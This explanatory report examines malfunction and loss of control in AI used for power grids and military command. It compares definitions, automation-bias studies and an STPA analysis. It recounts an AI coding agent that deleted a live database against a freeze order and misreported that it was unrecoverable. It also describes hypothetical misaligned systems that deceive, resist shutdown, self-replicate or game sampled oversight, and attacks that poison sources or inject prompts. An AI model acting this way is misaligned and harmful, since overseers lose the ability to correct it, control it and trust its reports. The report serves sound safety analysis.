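# Malfunction and loss of control in AI systems that serve critical infrastructure and military command

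## What does it mean for AI to be embedded in infrastructure or a chain of command?

Power companies, banks, network operators and armed forces are connecting artificial intelligence (AI) to the equipment and procedures they depend on. Some of these systems forecast demand or sort alarms, others propose a course of action, and a few carry it out. Two kinds of trouble can follow even if nobody in charge intends harm. In a malfunction, the AI system does not do what its makers or operators intended. In a loss of control, people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop it, though definitions differ on whether control must be hard to regain or impossible. The damage depends largely on what the system is used for. A wrong figure on a grid operator's screen can do far more harm than the same figure in a student's essay.

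A composite example is a control room that runs a region's high-voltage grid. The operators have to keep generation and consumption balanced at every moment, because otherwise the grid's frequency drifts from its set value (50 hertz in Europe), and they have to keep every line from carrying more than it can bear. A forecasting model predicts demand and the output of wind and solar plants for the coming hours. An assistant recommends switching, which means opening and closing connections inside substations so that power takes a different route. A third program buys reserve power and sends instructions to equipment itself, and the operators read in a log what it has done. When cloud arrives two hours early over a district full of solar panels and a line nears its limit, the operators look to these tools. Dutch and Swiss operators already work with tools close to the assistant and the third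 program.

The forecaster does one job, while a general-purpose AI model can write text, produce computer code, read a diagram and answer questions about a manual. Companies adapt such models to particular uses. The large language models behind chatbots are the best-known kind, and a vendor could build the switching assistant on one. The program that buys power is an AI agent, a system that uses software tools to take a series of actions toward a goal, with little or no human direction between steps. Its permissions are what its operators have authorised it to do with its tools and connections, for instance to buy reserve power up to a fixed sum but never to open a circuit breaker.

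The circuit breakers, meters and controllers at the far end are operational technology (OT), programmable equipment that monitors or changes something in the physical world. Factories, dams and waterworks also use it. The grid as a whole is critical infrastructure, the usual name for systems whose failure would seriously harm a country, such as power, water, finance, communications and transport. Definitions vary slightly. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) includes food and public administration, and *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI security in these sectors, includes health care.

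Command and control is the people, procedures and equipment through which commanders learn what is happening and direct their forces. Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the part that warns of nuclear attack, supports the decision to use nuclear weapons and transmits the order. Much as in a power grid's control room, sensors report data, someone works out what is happening, someone with authority decides what to do, and an instruction goes out. The obvious difference is that a military opponent tries to mislead commanders about what is happening.

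An AI system is embedded in infrastructure or a chain of command to the extent that people and machines further down the line act on its output and would struggle to manage without it. This depends only partly on where the system sits in the network. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency wrote with other US agencies and agencies in six other countries, sorts industrial networks into layers, from sensors and motors at level 0 to business offices at levels 4 and 5. Predictive models typically work in levels 0 to 3, and language models typically work in the offices, possibly on data exported from the plant. A chatbot in the offices is far from a circuit breaker in the network, but its answer can still affect the breaker if an operator reads it and phones in an instruction.

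### Four positions

It helps to ask what a person has to do before the AI's output has an effect. That gives four positions:

1. The AI selects the information people see.
2. It recommends what they should do.
3. It acts unless a person objects.
4. It acts alone.

Engineers have developed scales with more than four levels, but four are enough to trace how an error moves through an organisation. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the finer scales back to Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels for remotely controlling undersea vehicles.

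Selecting information is the least conspicuous of these roles. Power companies receive far more alarms than anyone can read, and *Control Room of the Future* (Choi, 2026) presents a dashboard named SEA-IT that applies an on-site AI model to the alarms from grid equipment. The military counterpart is Pathfinder, used by the North American Aerospace Defense Command, which watches for attacks on the United States and Canada. According to *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025), Pathfinder combines data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors into one picture. Before that, the data stayed in separate systems and no one saw all of it together.

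The best-documented civil example of a system that recommends actions is GridOptions, at the Dutch grid company TenneT. *GridOptions Tool*, by Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, describes the first version. Each evening, the software takes the next day's forecasts for a stretch of the 110-kilovolt network with nine controllable substations and calculates the power flows, hour by hour, for every arrangement of those substations that its filters admit. It discards the arrangements that would overload a line, combines the rest into plans for the whole day, and keeps some 20 to 30 plans that differ in how much switching they need and how much margin they leave. Operators compare these in a table and choose one. A system like this, in which a person must approve an action before the machine takes it, has a human in the loop. The Israeli military's Gospel system has the same role, processing battlefield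 data and making tactical recommendations.

In the third position, the AI system acts unless a person intervenes. In 2018 Google put an AI system in charge of cooling at several of its data centres. The system read thousands of sensors every five minutes and adjusted the cooling equipment. Staff could exit AI control at any time, and conventional rules would then take over. The American Patriot air-defence system has an automatic mode that fires at incoming missiles unless its crew steps in.

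The Swiss grid company Swissgrid has gone further. Its Optimizer works out how much balancing power the grid needs, picks the cheapest offers and activates them. Steiner's *Artificial intelligence in grid operations* describes operators who regularly check and categorise the results, so their judgement comes after the system has acted. The standard example of a weapon that acts alone is Israel's Harpy, a drone that circles over an area until it detects the emissions of an enemy radar and then dives into it, without anyone approving that particular target. Patriot and Harpy rely largely on fixed rules and use little machine learning, so they illustrate the positions better than they illustrate current AI.

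A system that acts unless someone objects comes closer to acting alone as the time to object shrinks, even if people formally have the right to object. Staff at a data centre have minutes to notice that a hall is warming up. A missile crew may have seconds, and may know nothing about the target except what the same system displays.

A model's capability does not determine which position it holds. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* that autonomy is a design decision. A highly capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every step, while a simple program that runs calculations in the background all day has a lot. They also separate autonomy from the range of things an agent can do, which depends on its tools. An agent can therefore have an advisory role, like the one described in Eurelectric's *Enline* (2026), which runs a utility's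 grid-analysis software by itself and then briefs the operators. People choose a system's position and can change it later. Swissgrid's Optimizer began as decision support and went into service as an autopilot between January and May 2025.

### Why an AI that only advises still matters

One can reasonably argue that systems that select or recommend are not a worry, because they touch no equipment and a trained person will reject bad advice before it does harm. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) puts the important threshold at the point where agents execute actions, because failures then become unwanted actions, some of them irreversible. A programmer can undo an agent's change to source code, but an operator cannot undo a command to a chemical process. GridOptions is a strong example of an advisory system. Its plans arrive the evening before, TenneT's ordinary simulation software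 recalculates the flows for each plan on the shortlist, and the operators compare them with plans they already know, so a poor recommendation should waste only a few minutes.

Without the spare hours and the independent simulation, the safeguard is much weaker. Operators first lose the ability to notice omissions, because they can reject a bad proposal they see but can't respond to an alarm that never appears. CISA warns that operators who rely heavily on AI can miss safety-critical information when the AI misses it, and can lose the skills they need to run the equipment by hand. In the imagined control room, the operators received no order from the forecast, but they had no reason to prepare because it missed the cloud.

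Recommendations have a less obvious version of the same effect, because whoever draws up the list of options has already made most of the choice. The GridOptions software leaves out any arrangement that opens more than three of the couplers joining a substation's busbars, the heavy conductors where lines meet. That is a sensible engineering limit, and the operators helped to shape the tool. Still, *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) lists several improvements still to be made, including a way for operators to enter their own plan and compare it with the software's. The paper classifies GridOptions as "AI-assisted full human control". The word "full" seems to overstate the operators' control, since the category allows software to gather and combine the information and possibly select the decision, as long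 as a person carries it out.

Another problem is automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's output and discount evidence against it. It is strongest on a busy shift, when a plausible answer is already on the screen. Language models add to the risk because they can invent facts and state them fluently, and CISA concludes that they "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for OT. TenneT designed GridOptions partly to counter automation bias. The tool shows the advantages and drawbacks of several plans instead of one answer to accept or reject, and Leyli-abadi and colleagues expect this to reduce both too much reliance and too little.

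Operators can also rely on AI too little. Swissgrid's operators hardly used the Optimizer while it was only an adviser, because they were sceptical and short of time, so the company brought interns into the control centre to raise the usage rate. Steiner presents this as a success story, and in cost terms it may be one. It also shows that a human check can disappear without anyone trusting the machine too much, since automating the step spared operators the chore of consulting the adviser. This is a single case from the company's own blog, but the pressure behind it is unlikely to be unique to Switzerland.

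US Strategic Command, which is responsible for American nuclear forces, seems to accept the point about advice. In its 2025 posture statement, quoted by Mishra and Reiner, it promises to keep a person in the loop for any action critical to "informing and executing" a presidential decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. Because it includes "informing", the promise also covers the warning data and analysis that the President receives before giving any order.

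### Malfunction, misuse and attack

People use "AI failure" for very different events, which differ in who intended what. The switching assistant malfunctions if it recommends closing a connection that would overload a line because its grid diagram is out of date. Everyone involved wanted a safe grid. In misuse, the system works and a person deliberately uses it to do harm, as when a disgruntled employee asks the assistant for the switching sequence that would black out a city and gets a correct one. Bengio and colleagues call this malicious use and treat it separately from malfunctions.

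An outside attack comes from someone with no legitimate role in the system. It need not involve the operator's AI, since someone who steals an engineer's password can open breakers directly. If the attacker uses their own AI to help plan the attack, the event is both an attack on the grid and a misuse of that AI.

Attackers can also cause malfunctions. Thapa and colleagues describe a hypothetical grid company whose AI assistant draws on engineering manuals, incident tickets, suppliers' notices and internal procedures. An intruder, who needs no access to the breakers, corrupts one of these sources or a software update to the model. During a tense shift, the assistant recommends an unsafe switching action that looks like normal procedure, and a tired, rushed operator accepts it. Other tools then reuse the false information, which slows the recovery. Attackers can get the same result through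 prompt injection, by hiding instructions in material that a language model will read.

To the operator, that episode looks just like an accidental fault, because in both cases the AI makes a confident recommendation that turns out to be wrong. The cause matters for the repair, since retraining a model won't stop an intruder who can still edit its sources, and better passwords won't correct an outdated diagram. To tell the cases apart afterwards, investigators need a record of the AI's inputs and outputs. CISA advises infrastructure owners to log both, and to give the AI an identity in the logs that is distinct from those of human users and ordinary machines.

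## What counts as a malfunction, and what counts as loss of control?

People can use logs to establish why an AI system went wrong and still disagree about whether anyone lost control of it. There is little disagreement about the word "malfunction", which Bengio and colleagues define much as people ordinarily use it. Loss of control has several competing definitions, and whether an event qualifies can depend on which one is used. A software accident in July 2025 is a good test case because it was small, public and reversible.

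### The deleted database

Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, was trying out Replit's AI agent for writing and running code. He had declared a "code and action freeze", a measure to prevent any changes to live systems (Fortune, 2025), and had told the agent "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission" (Tom's Hardware). On the ninth day he found that the agent had deleted a live database anyway. According to the agent, the database held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies.

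The agent also reported that the data was gone for good. According to Vanlightly's personal engineering blog, Lemkin tried a rollback anyway, restoring the database to an earlier saved state, and it worked. SFist (2025) reports that Replit confirmed the recovery and called the agent's wrong answer a "hallucination", the usual term for something a model makes up. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable, and the company began automatically separating customers' test databases from their live ones. The AI Incident Database's page on *SaaStr* adds reports of fabricated test results and fake data.

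Most of the detail comes from Lemkin's posts and the agent's own messages, at least one of which was false, so the exact counts may be wrong. But Masad publicly confirmed that the agent deleted live data.

### Five definitions

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a set of commitments that AI developers can sign. Its safety chapter, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, defines loss of control as the risk that people can no longer "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Read literally, this covers the loss of any one of the three abilities, even if people could easily get it back. It therefore covers Lemkin's case, because he could not reliably direct the agent, which deleted his database after he told it to change nothing.

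*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, makes this point and then argues that the drafters can't have meant it. The Code treats loss of control as a "systemic risk", which must have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale between businesses. An incident at one company, whose records were restored, meets neither condition. That seems the right reading of the Code. However, the Code lists "difficult or impossible to reverse" only among the characteristics that contribute to a systemic risk, not among the essential ones, so a failure that significantly affected the market could count even if engineers fixed it the same afternoon.

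Bengio and colleagues define loss of control much more narrowly. In their definition, one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". Their glossary keeps a slightly different phrase from the 2025 edition, "no clear path to regaining control". A runaway program that could be removed only by shutting down every data centre it ran in would meet the first definition but not the second, because the path would be clear but extremely costly. The deleted database meets neither. Bengio and colleagues also put today's unwanted AI behaviour in a separate chapter on reliability, and reserve loss of control for far more capable systems that undermine human oversight. There is a good case for this, because if the term already covers a botched coding session, it won't alarm anyone when something much worse happens.

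A US bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, is at the other extreme. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced it that September. It lists seven kinds of behaviour, any one of which is enough, including acting contrary to instructions, going beyond the intended scope and subverting shutdown mechanisms. Only the last item, unpredictable behaviour, has to be harmful. The deletion qualifies on at least two grounds, as a breach of instructions and of an operator's rule. A chatbot that answers in French after its user has asked for English would also qualify, because it acts contrary to instructions.

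The bill's broad definition of loss of control is easier to defend given how the bill would use it. The Department of Energy would test advanced AI systems and collect data on how likely such incidents are. Developers would be fined for refusing to take part, or for releasing a system without taking part, but not for how their systems behave. Counting trivial cases does little harm in a testing programme, though the same definition would be a poor trigger for an emergency order. The bill also lists threats to the safety or reliability of critical infrastructure as a separate kind of incident, so a blackout could count without being classed as loss of control.

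*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND report by Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), defines loss of control as human oversight failing to "adequately constrain" an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. Because this definition places the failure in the oversight rather than in the machine, it suits people who have to decide when to step in. Oversight failed in Lemkin's case, but the consequences were not catastrophic, so the case fits the definition only if "potentially" covers what the same agent might have done with a hospital's records. Somani and colleagues found no clear threshold in the AI industry's safety frameworks for when an incident should set off an emergency response, and they recommend that governments agree on a shared definition.

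The last of the five definitions comes from the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) defines loss of control as an AI system departing so far from its authorised constraints that its human operator can no longer "prevent, constrain, or revert" unwanted outcomes. Lemkin found the deletion too late to prevent it, but he could reverse it. Without a backup, the same deletion would have come much closer to loss of control. Whether an incident counts as loss of control therefore depends partly on how well the operator prepared. Infrastructure companies may find this the most useful feature of the definition, because preparation is the part they can change.

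The wording has a flaw that matters for physical systems. In their introduction, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues instead describe an operator who cannot return "the system to a previous safe state". For a database, the two versions mean much the same thing. On a power grid, engineers might restore the software within an hour but be unable to undo the deaths that the blackout caused.

| Definition | Must control be hard to regain? | Must there be harm? | Does it cover the deletion? |
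|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | No | Not in the definition, but a systemic risk needs a significant market impact | Literally yes, probably not in intent |
| Bengio and colleagues | Yes | No | No |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | No | Only in one of seven parts | Yes |
| Somani and colleagues | Not specified | Yes, potentially catastrophic | Doubtful |
| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues | Yes, the operator cannot reverse the outcome | Yes, an unwanted outcome | No |

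Four of the five cover only general-purpose AI, a limit that the table leaves out. Bengio and colleagues and Somani and colleagues write about general-purpose AI as a whole, the EU Code covers only general-purpose models with systemic risk, and Tkeshelashvili and colleagues deal chiefly with language models. Only the bill defines a loss-of-control scenario for any AI system. A program that does one job, such as Swissgrid's Optimizer for buying balancing power, would fall outside the other four even if its operators couldn't switch it off. The restriction makes sense if the worry is a machine that can plan ways to evade human control. It makes much less sense for a control room, because operators who can't stop an automatic buyer have the same problem whatever else the software can do.

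Older safety fields use "loss of control" more broadly. Stix and colleagues found that US road-safety regulators apply it to a car rotating away from the path its driver intended, and aviation authorities to an aircraft leaving its intended flight path. Drivers and pilots often regain control in these cases. In defence, the phrase can mean that an enemy has taken control of a weapon. Anyone who comes to AI from power engineering or the armed forces will probably think of the broader meaning first.

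### Misalignment and pure malfunction

People also disagree about what happens inside the machine. Stix and colleagues divide malfunctions into two kinds. In misalignment, the system pursues goals other than those its makers or operators intended. A pure malfunction is any other failure to work as intended, such as a software fault, an invented fact or a misread sensor.

Bengio and colleagues describe a small-scale example of misalignment. Researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin in a video game, always with the coin in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent still steered competently through the level, but it ignored the coin and went to the old location. It had learned something closer to "go to that spot" than the goal the researchers intended, "get the coin".

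Stix and colleagues give an example of pure malfunction that users discovered in GPT-2 and GPT-3, two early language models. When asked what the string "SolidGoldMagicarp" referred to, the model explained the word "distribute". Language models read text in chunks called tokens, and this string was a token so rare that the model had not learned to handle it properly. The error does not suggest that the model had a goal of its own, and its makers had no reason to look for it.

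Both kinds could occur in the imagined grid control room. The switching assistant that recommends an overload because its diagram is out of date has a pure malfunction. If its makers had instead rewarded it during training for keeping the number of alarms low, it might have learned to choose switching plans that keep lines out of range of the alarm sensors. It would then be misaligned, even though its alarm statistics would look excellent.

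The difference matters most when someone tries to correct the system. A system that fails because of an outdated diagram will not resist having the diagram replaced. According to Bengio and colleagues, a misaligned system might give false information, conceal what it is doing or resist shutdown, because correction would interfere with its goal. Those behaviours could turn a fault into loss of control in their strict sense. A pure malfunction can still do as much damage in the short run, and operators of a fast-moving system may not have time to correct it.

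In practice the two are hard to tell apart. The coin agent looked perfect until the researchers tested it with the coin moved. The press accounts of the deleted database include no such test. That agent may have prioritized completing its programming task over the freeze, which would be a modest form of misalignment, or it may have lost track of the instruction. Its false statement about the rollback is just as ambiguous. Lemkin thought the agent had lied, at least about some things, while Replit called the statement a hallucination.

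Some writers use "misalignment" more loosely, which makes cases harder to classify. Bengio and colleagues describe an early chatbot that produced threats of blackmail as misaligned "in the sense that it produced outputs no one intended". In that sense, nearly every invented fact would also be misalignment, and the distinction would be of little use.

### Does loss of control require a malfunction?

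Stix and colleagues claim that loss of control is implausible without a malfunction. They compare the situation to a bomb. The wires and explosives are an AI system with enough capability, access and permissions to cause a disaster, which they call a "state of vulnerability". The spark is a malfunction of either kind, which they argue will come sooner or later. Neither is enough alone. They support the claim partly by citing two documents. The EU Code lists misalignment as a possible source of the risk, and the *International AI Safety Report* puts loss of control under malfunctions. This shows how the drafters categorized the risks, but it doesn't rule out loss of control without a malfunction.

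Misuse could cause loss of control without any malfunction. Bengio and colleagues note that someone could design or instruct an AI system to undermine human control, out of malice, a belief that AI should have more independence, or emotional attachment to the system. For example, an engineer might build an agent to copy itself from server to server and ignore every order to stop. If the agent does this, it is working as intended, but no one can control it, including the engineer.

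Stix and colleagues mention misuse only in footnotes, as one way a malfunction might arise, and do not go into detail. This description fits an intruder who corrupts a grid company's manuals, because the assistant then gives advice that its operators never intended. It fits less easily when a customer breaks the restrictions on a model that someone else built, though the model is still no longer doing what its developer wanted. It is false when the saboteur built the model, because the model then does what its developer intended. Defining malfunction as failure to do what society intended would make the description true in that case too, but it would leave the word almost meaningless.

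Gradual dependence is a more common worry. Bengio and colleagues call it passive loss of control, in which people adopt AI so widely for decisions and other important functions that their own control erodes. Their chapter covers only active loss of control, in which the AI system itself undermines human control. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues make a similar distinction between losing control *of* AI and losing control *to* AI. They also quote *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, which warns that militaries and companies could become so dependent on automation that "humans no longer have meaningful control".

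Swissgrid's Optimizer shows how loss of control could begin without a malfunction. Operators had little time for the tool when it only gave advice, so the company let it act by itself. If a utility worked this way for ten years, its staff might still be able to shut down the AI, as the EU wording requires, but no longer know how to balance the grid without it.

Stix and colleagues could reasonably reply that dependence is part of the vulnerability, like the wires and explosives, and that harm would still require a malfunction. This is convincing for blackouts and missed attack warnings, because a grid whose software works perfectly does not go dark for lack of human skill. It is weaker where the loss of control is itself the harm. A general staff that can no longer judge its software's plans has lost something even if every plan is sound, because it would not notice if the plans stopped serving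 the government's aims. Stix and colleagues leave human disempowerment out of their study because they consider it too uncertain for their method. Their claim therefore holds for accidents, but they give little basis for extending it to deliberate release or a gradual surrender of control.

### Apollo's three degrees

Stix and colleagues tried to find out what people mean by loss of control when they describe it in detail, rather than choosing a single definition. They collected 130 works from universities, think tanks and government agencies, and looked for passages that traced, step by step, how an AI system could bring about some outcome. They kept a scenario if it could reasonably fit any of four definitions: those of the EU Code, the bill, the 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, and the Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities by an international group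 of experts. Of the 40 scenarios that remained, only 12 described the outcome concretely enough to estimate its economic cost.

Half of the 12 prices come from existing estimates for the same or very similar events, and half from the team's own rough calculations. Four of the 12 scenarios end in human extinction. Two disrupt critical infrastructure, two involve engineered pandemics, and the rest cover war, a cybersecurity incident, economic disruption and mass manipulation. The cheapest costs about $30 billion and the most expensive about $550 trillion. Stix and colleagues placed each on a scale from 0 to 100 with the formula

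100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) / log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴)

so that $30 billion lands at about 71 and $550 trillion at 100.

They then drew two lines across the graph. The lower one, at about $1.4 billion or 62 on the scale, adapts a threshold that the US government's 2011 Strategic National Risk Assessment used to decide which events were large enough to count as national. The upper one marks an existential catastrophe. An event below the lower line is a "deviation", which does some harm, is fairly easy to contain and does not count as loss of control. Between the two lines is "bounded" loss of control, which does great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and total, as in extinction. Eight scenarios are bounded and four are strict. In one of the bounded scenarios, an AI system locks administrators out of critical systems, and hospitals and ports slow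 drastically until people take the systems offline and begin a slow recovery. The deleted database is a deviation.

The survey gives good evidence that scenario writers have large events in mind. One of its four filters was the bill's broad definition, which could have let in a small mishap, yet none appeared among the 12 scenarios. But the sample favours large events anyway, because the team chose works about future AI progress and about capabilities that undermine control, and people who write about those subjects are seldom interested in minor incidents such as a lost customer list. The survey also does not show where the lower threshold should be. The least costly scenario costs more than twenty times the threshold, so a threshold of $5 billion or $20 billion would sort all 12 the same way.

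The choice of threshold matters for infrastructure. The 2011 assessment used several thresholds, and Stix and colleagues took the highest, which applied to cyberattacks on data. The threshold for cyberattacks on physical infrastructure was $100 million. An AI failure that did $500 million of damage to a power network would therefore count only as a deviation on Apollo's scale, although the 2011 assessment would have treated a cyberattack that did the same damage as a national event.

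A more serious problem is how the graph measures its two axes, severity and persistence. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to stop the AI system from doing further harm and to interrupt the harm already under way. Stix and colleagues use the same cost estimate for both, as they say in a footnote, so every scenario must fall on the diagonal. The graph can't show whether severe events are also persistent, because the method assumes they are.

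Apollo defends its scale on the grounds that longer blackouts, heatwaves, recessions and banking crises cost more than shorter ones. That is true within one kind of event, but the costlier of two different kinds of event is not necessarily harder to stop. Suppose a trading program loses $5 billion in ten minutes and a supervisor then switches it off. Apollo's scale classes this as bounded loss of control, which is supposed to be difficult to contain. Now suppose an agent copies itself onto thousands of computers around the world, where it does very little but nobody can get rid of it. If the damage is a few million dollars, the scale classes this as a deviation, which is supposed to be easy to contain. Yet only the agent meets the definition of loss of control that Bengio and colleagues use.

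Stix and colleagues believe the two measures are nearly equivalent for the 12 scenarios they plotted, and list cases where the measures differ as a subject for future research. Those cases are probably the important ones for infrastructure and military command, where a brief failure can do great harm.

### Classifying an event

It is more useful to keep the damage apart from the question of control, and to ask three things about any event in order.

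1. What failed? If the AI did what its operators intended and a person used it to do harm, the event is misuse. If it did something they did not intend, it is a malfunction, even if an intruder caused it. The malfunction is misalignment if there is evidence that the system was pursuing a goal of its own, for instance by heading for the same result after circumstances changed. It is a pure malfunction if investigators find an ordinary fault. Often the honest entry is "unresolved".
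2. Could people stop it in time? The process sets the deadline, which may be minutes or seconds away. People have to stop both the AI and whatever it has set going, since switching off the software does not reclose a breaker.
3. Did they regain control, and at what cost? If they did so readily, the event was at most a temporary loss of control, which the EU wording can cover and the strict definitions do not. If regaining control was extremely costly or proved impossible, and the system was a general-purpose one, the event also meets the definition of Bengio and colleagues.

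Lemkin's case counts as a malfunction, though its kind is unresolved. He could not stop it in time, but recovery was quick and easy. The same was true of the trading program, although that malfunction cost $5 billion. The agent that nobody can remove gets the worst possible answer to the third question, on recovery, however little damage it has done so far. An early warning system should flag that agent at once, but a scale based on cost would rank it below a day of heavy stock market losses.

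The procedure works less well for events without a clear beginning. Stix and colleagues call loss of control a "creeping problem" because it may be impossible to say when control was lost, especially before any damage appears. When dependence grows gradually, the answer to the first question is "nothing", and there is no specific moment about which to ask the second. Only the third can be tested in advance, by having operators run the grid for a shift without the software.

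## How does one model's error become a failure of the whole system?

An AI system's error has to pass through several steps before it harms anything outside the system. Suppose a maintenance crew has taken a line out of service, but the grid diagram behind the switching assistant still shows it as available. In the imagined control room, the chain could run as follows:

1. The assistant produces a wrong output, a recommendation to open a coupler that the grid now needs closed.
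2. An operator accepts it, because it looks like the plan that worked yesterday. Another program could accept it just as easily.
3. Someone acts on it and opens the coupler.
4. The error spreads to connected systems. Power shifts to a neighbouring line, and the program that buys reserve power reacts to the changed flows with purchases that make the overload worse.
5. Correction fails. The operators notice the overload and ask the assistant for a way out, and it answers from the same outdated diagram.

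A barrier at any step can stop the accident. If four barriers each let through one error in ten and failed independently, together they would let through one in 10,000. Here they were not independent, because the same outdated diagram produced the bad advice and spoiled the correction.

### Accidents as failures of control

Safety engineers can use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to trace how one error leads to a system failure. The procedure starts from the losses people want to prevent and works back to the instructions that could cause them. It is based on the System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP), which Nancy Leveson set out in a 2012 book and which treats accidents as failures of control. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to systems that contain AI.

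The basic unit in STPA is a loop in which a controller, often a person, sends instructions through an actuator to some process, and a sensor reports back what the process is doing. In a control room, the operators are the controllers, the circuit breakers are actuators, and the meters and alarms are sensors. The operators choose instructions based on their understanding of the grid, which is called a process model. An instruction can be unsafe in four ways: it is missing when the process needs it, it does harm when given, it comes at the wrong time, or it lasts for the wrong length of time.

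A system can fail even when every part works as intended. The maintenance crew may update the diagram at the end of each shift, as the rules require, while the assistant calculates correctly from a diagram that is out of date mid-shift and the operator follows the approved procedure. The accident comes from the combination of the three, so inspecting each one separately would miss the cause.

As a demonstration, Barrett and colleagues analyze a hypothetical intelligence agency that has legal access to suspects' chat groups. An AI agent reads the conversations and flags any that suggest a planned bombing. Human overseers check samples of flagged and unflagged conversations, compare them with information from other sources, and adjust the agent when it seems to be missing things. The loss they are trying to prevent is a bomb exploding in a crowded place.

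Any part of this loop can cause the system to miss a threat. The overseers may miscalculate the agent's error rate from their samples and fail to change it when they should. Plotters may adopt a new code while the update that would catch it waits for testing and approval. The overseers may also order the agent to flag every conversation that contains a certain term, and the agent may ignore the order because the false alarms would overwhelm the human analysts. If the overseers treat this as mere disobedience and force the change through, they make a missed bomb more likely. An agent with goals of its own might predict which conversations the overseers will sample and behave well only in those.

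These are thought experiments, so they don't show how often such failures happen. They do show that ordinary office faults can be enough to cause one, and that a correction can itself cause the harm. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that they analyse a single loop with human controllers and leave out interactions between separate AI systems, and they don't claim that their framework is better than others.

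### Why people accept wrong advice

Researchers have studied the acceptance step more than any other. In its summary of the literature, *Trusting the Tool* (2026) divides the mistakes caused by automation bias into errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which they miss a problem because the machine did not flag it.

One of the largest effects comes from a radiology experiment described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms, with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.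 The researchers had made up the suggestions, so the result shows how radiologists respond to advice they believe comes from a machine, but not how often a real tool would mislead them.

The largest of these experiments, *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), had 2,784 online workers check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Each person judged whether the proposed value for each of ten tables was correct. Some only had to mark wrong values, while others also had to enter the right ones. The second group marked fewer values as wrong and missed more errors.

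Bengio and colleagues cite this as evidence of automation bias, along with the finding that people who viewed AI favourably corrected fewer errors. They omit that the extra work also made people less likely to change values that were already right, so overall accuracy did not fall. This offers a grid operator little reassurance, because a missed error usually does more harm than an unnecessary check.

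In the same experiment, half the participants saw three wrong suggestions at the start and half saw three correct ones, but this made no meaningful difference to how they treated later suggestions. Bengio and colleagues, however, report research in which early experience with a system strongly shapes later behaviour. The experiment also offered a bonus to the most accurate tenth of participants, which did not help, though it was only £0.75.

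The kind of error mattered much more. Participants caught 82% of the errors that were like a misspelt number, but only 31% of those they could recognise only by understanding the rules for what counts as an emission. That is worrying for control rooms, where a dangerous recommendation is more likely to break an engineering rule than to contain a typing mistake. However, as Beck and colleagues acknowledge, the experiment had no group that worked without AI suggestions. The low 31% may be partly due to the difficulty of the rules, and people might have done just as badly alone.

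Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, showed 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, pictures of aircraft and gave them seven or ten seconds to decide whether each was friendly or hostile. The cadets then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. An earlier survey had given the same task to 702 young people with some university education, from nine countries. In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, and the survey respondents in 9.0%. These percentages include trials in which the advice was right. For trials in which it was wrong, estimates from the statistical model are about 8% and 18%.

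Kahn and colleagues think that training helps explain the difference. This is plausible, but the cadets also did better in the practice rounds and took the survey three years later. Both groups apparently rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, but this probably overstates their distrust of AI. The number of trials behind that figure is close to the total number of easier rounds with AI advice, so the figure seems to include people who were already right and had nothing to change.

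The design may also have protected people from automation bias, because they had to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's advice. *Trusting the Tool* lists this among the measures that reduce over-reliance, whereas explanations of the AI's answer can increase it. Operators lack this protection if their control room displays a recommended plan before they have chosen their own.

Some studies find little or no automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found it and four that did not. All four negative studies gave experts the kind of task they do at work, whereas many of the positive ones used online workers with no stake in the answer. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in real clinics, where the notes of doctors who received a chatbot's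 assessment were practically indistinguishable from those of doctors who did not. This is good evidence against wholesale copying, but it doesn't show what the doctors would have done with a wrong assessment.

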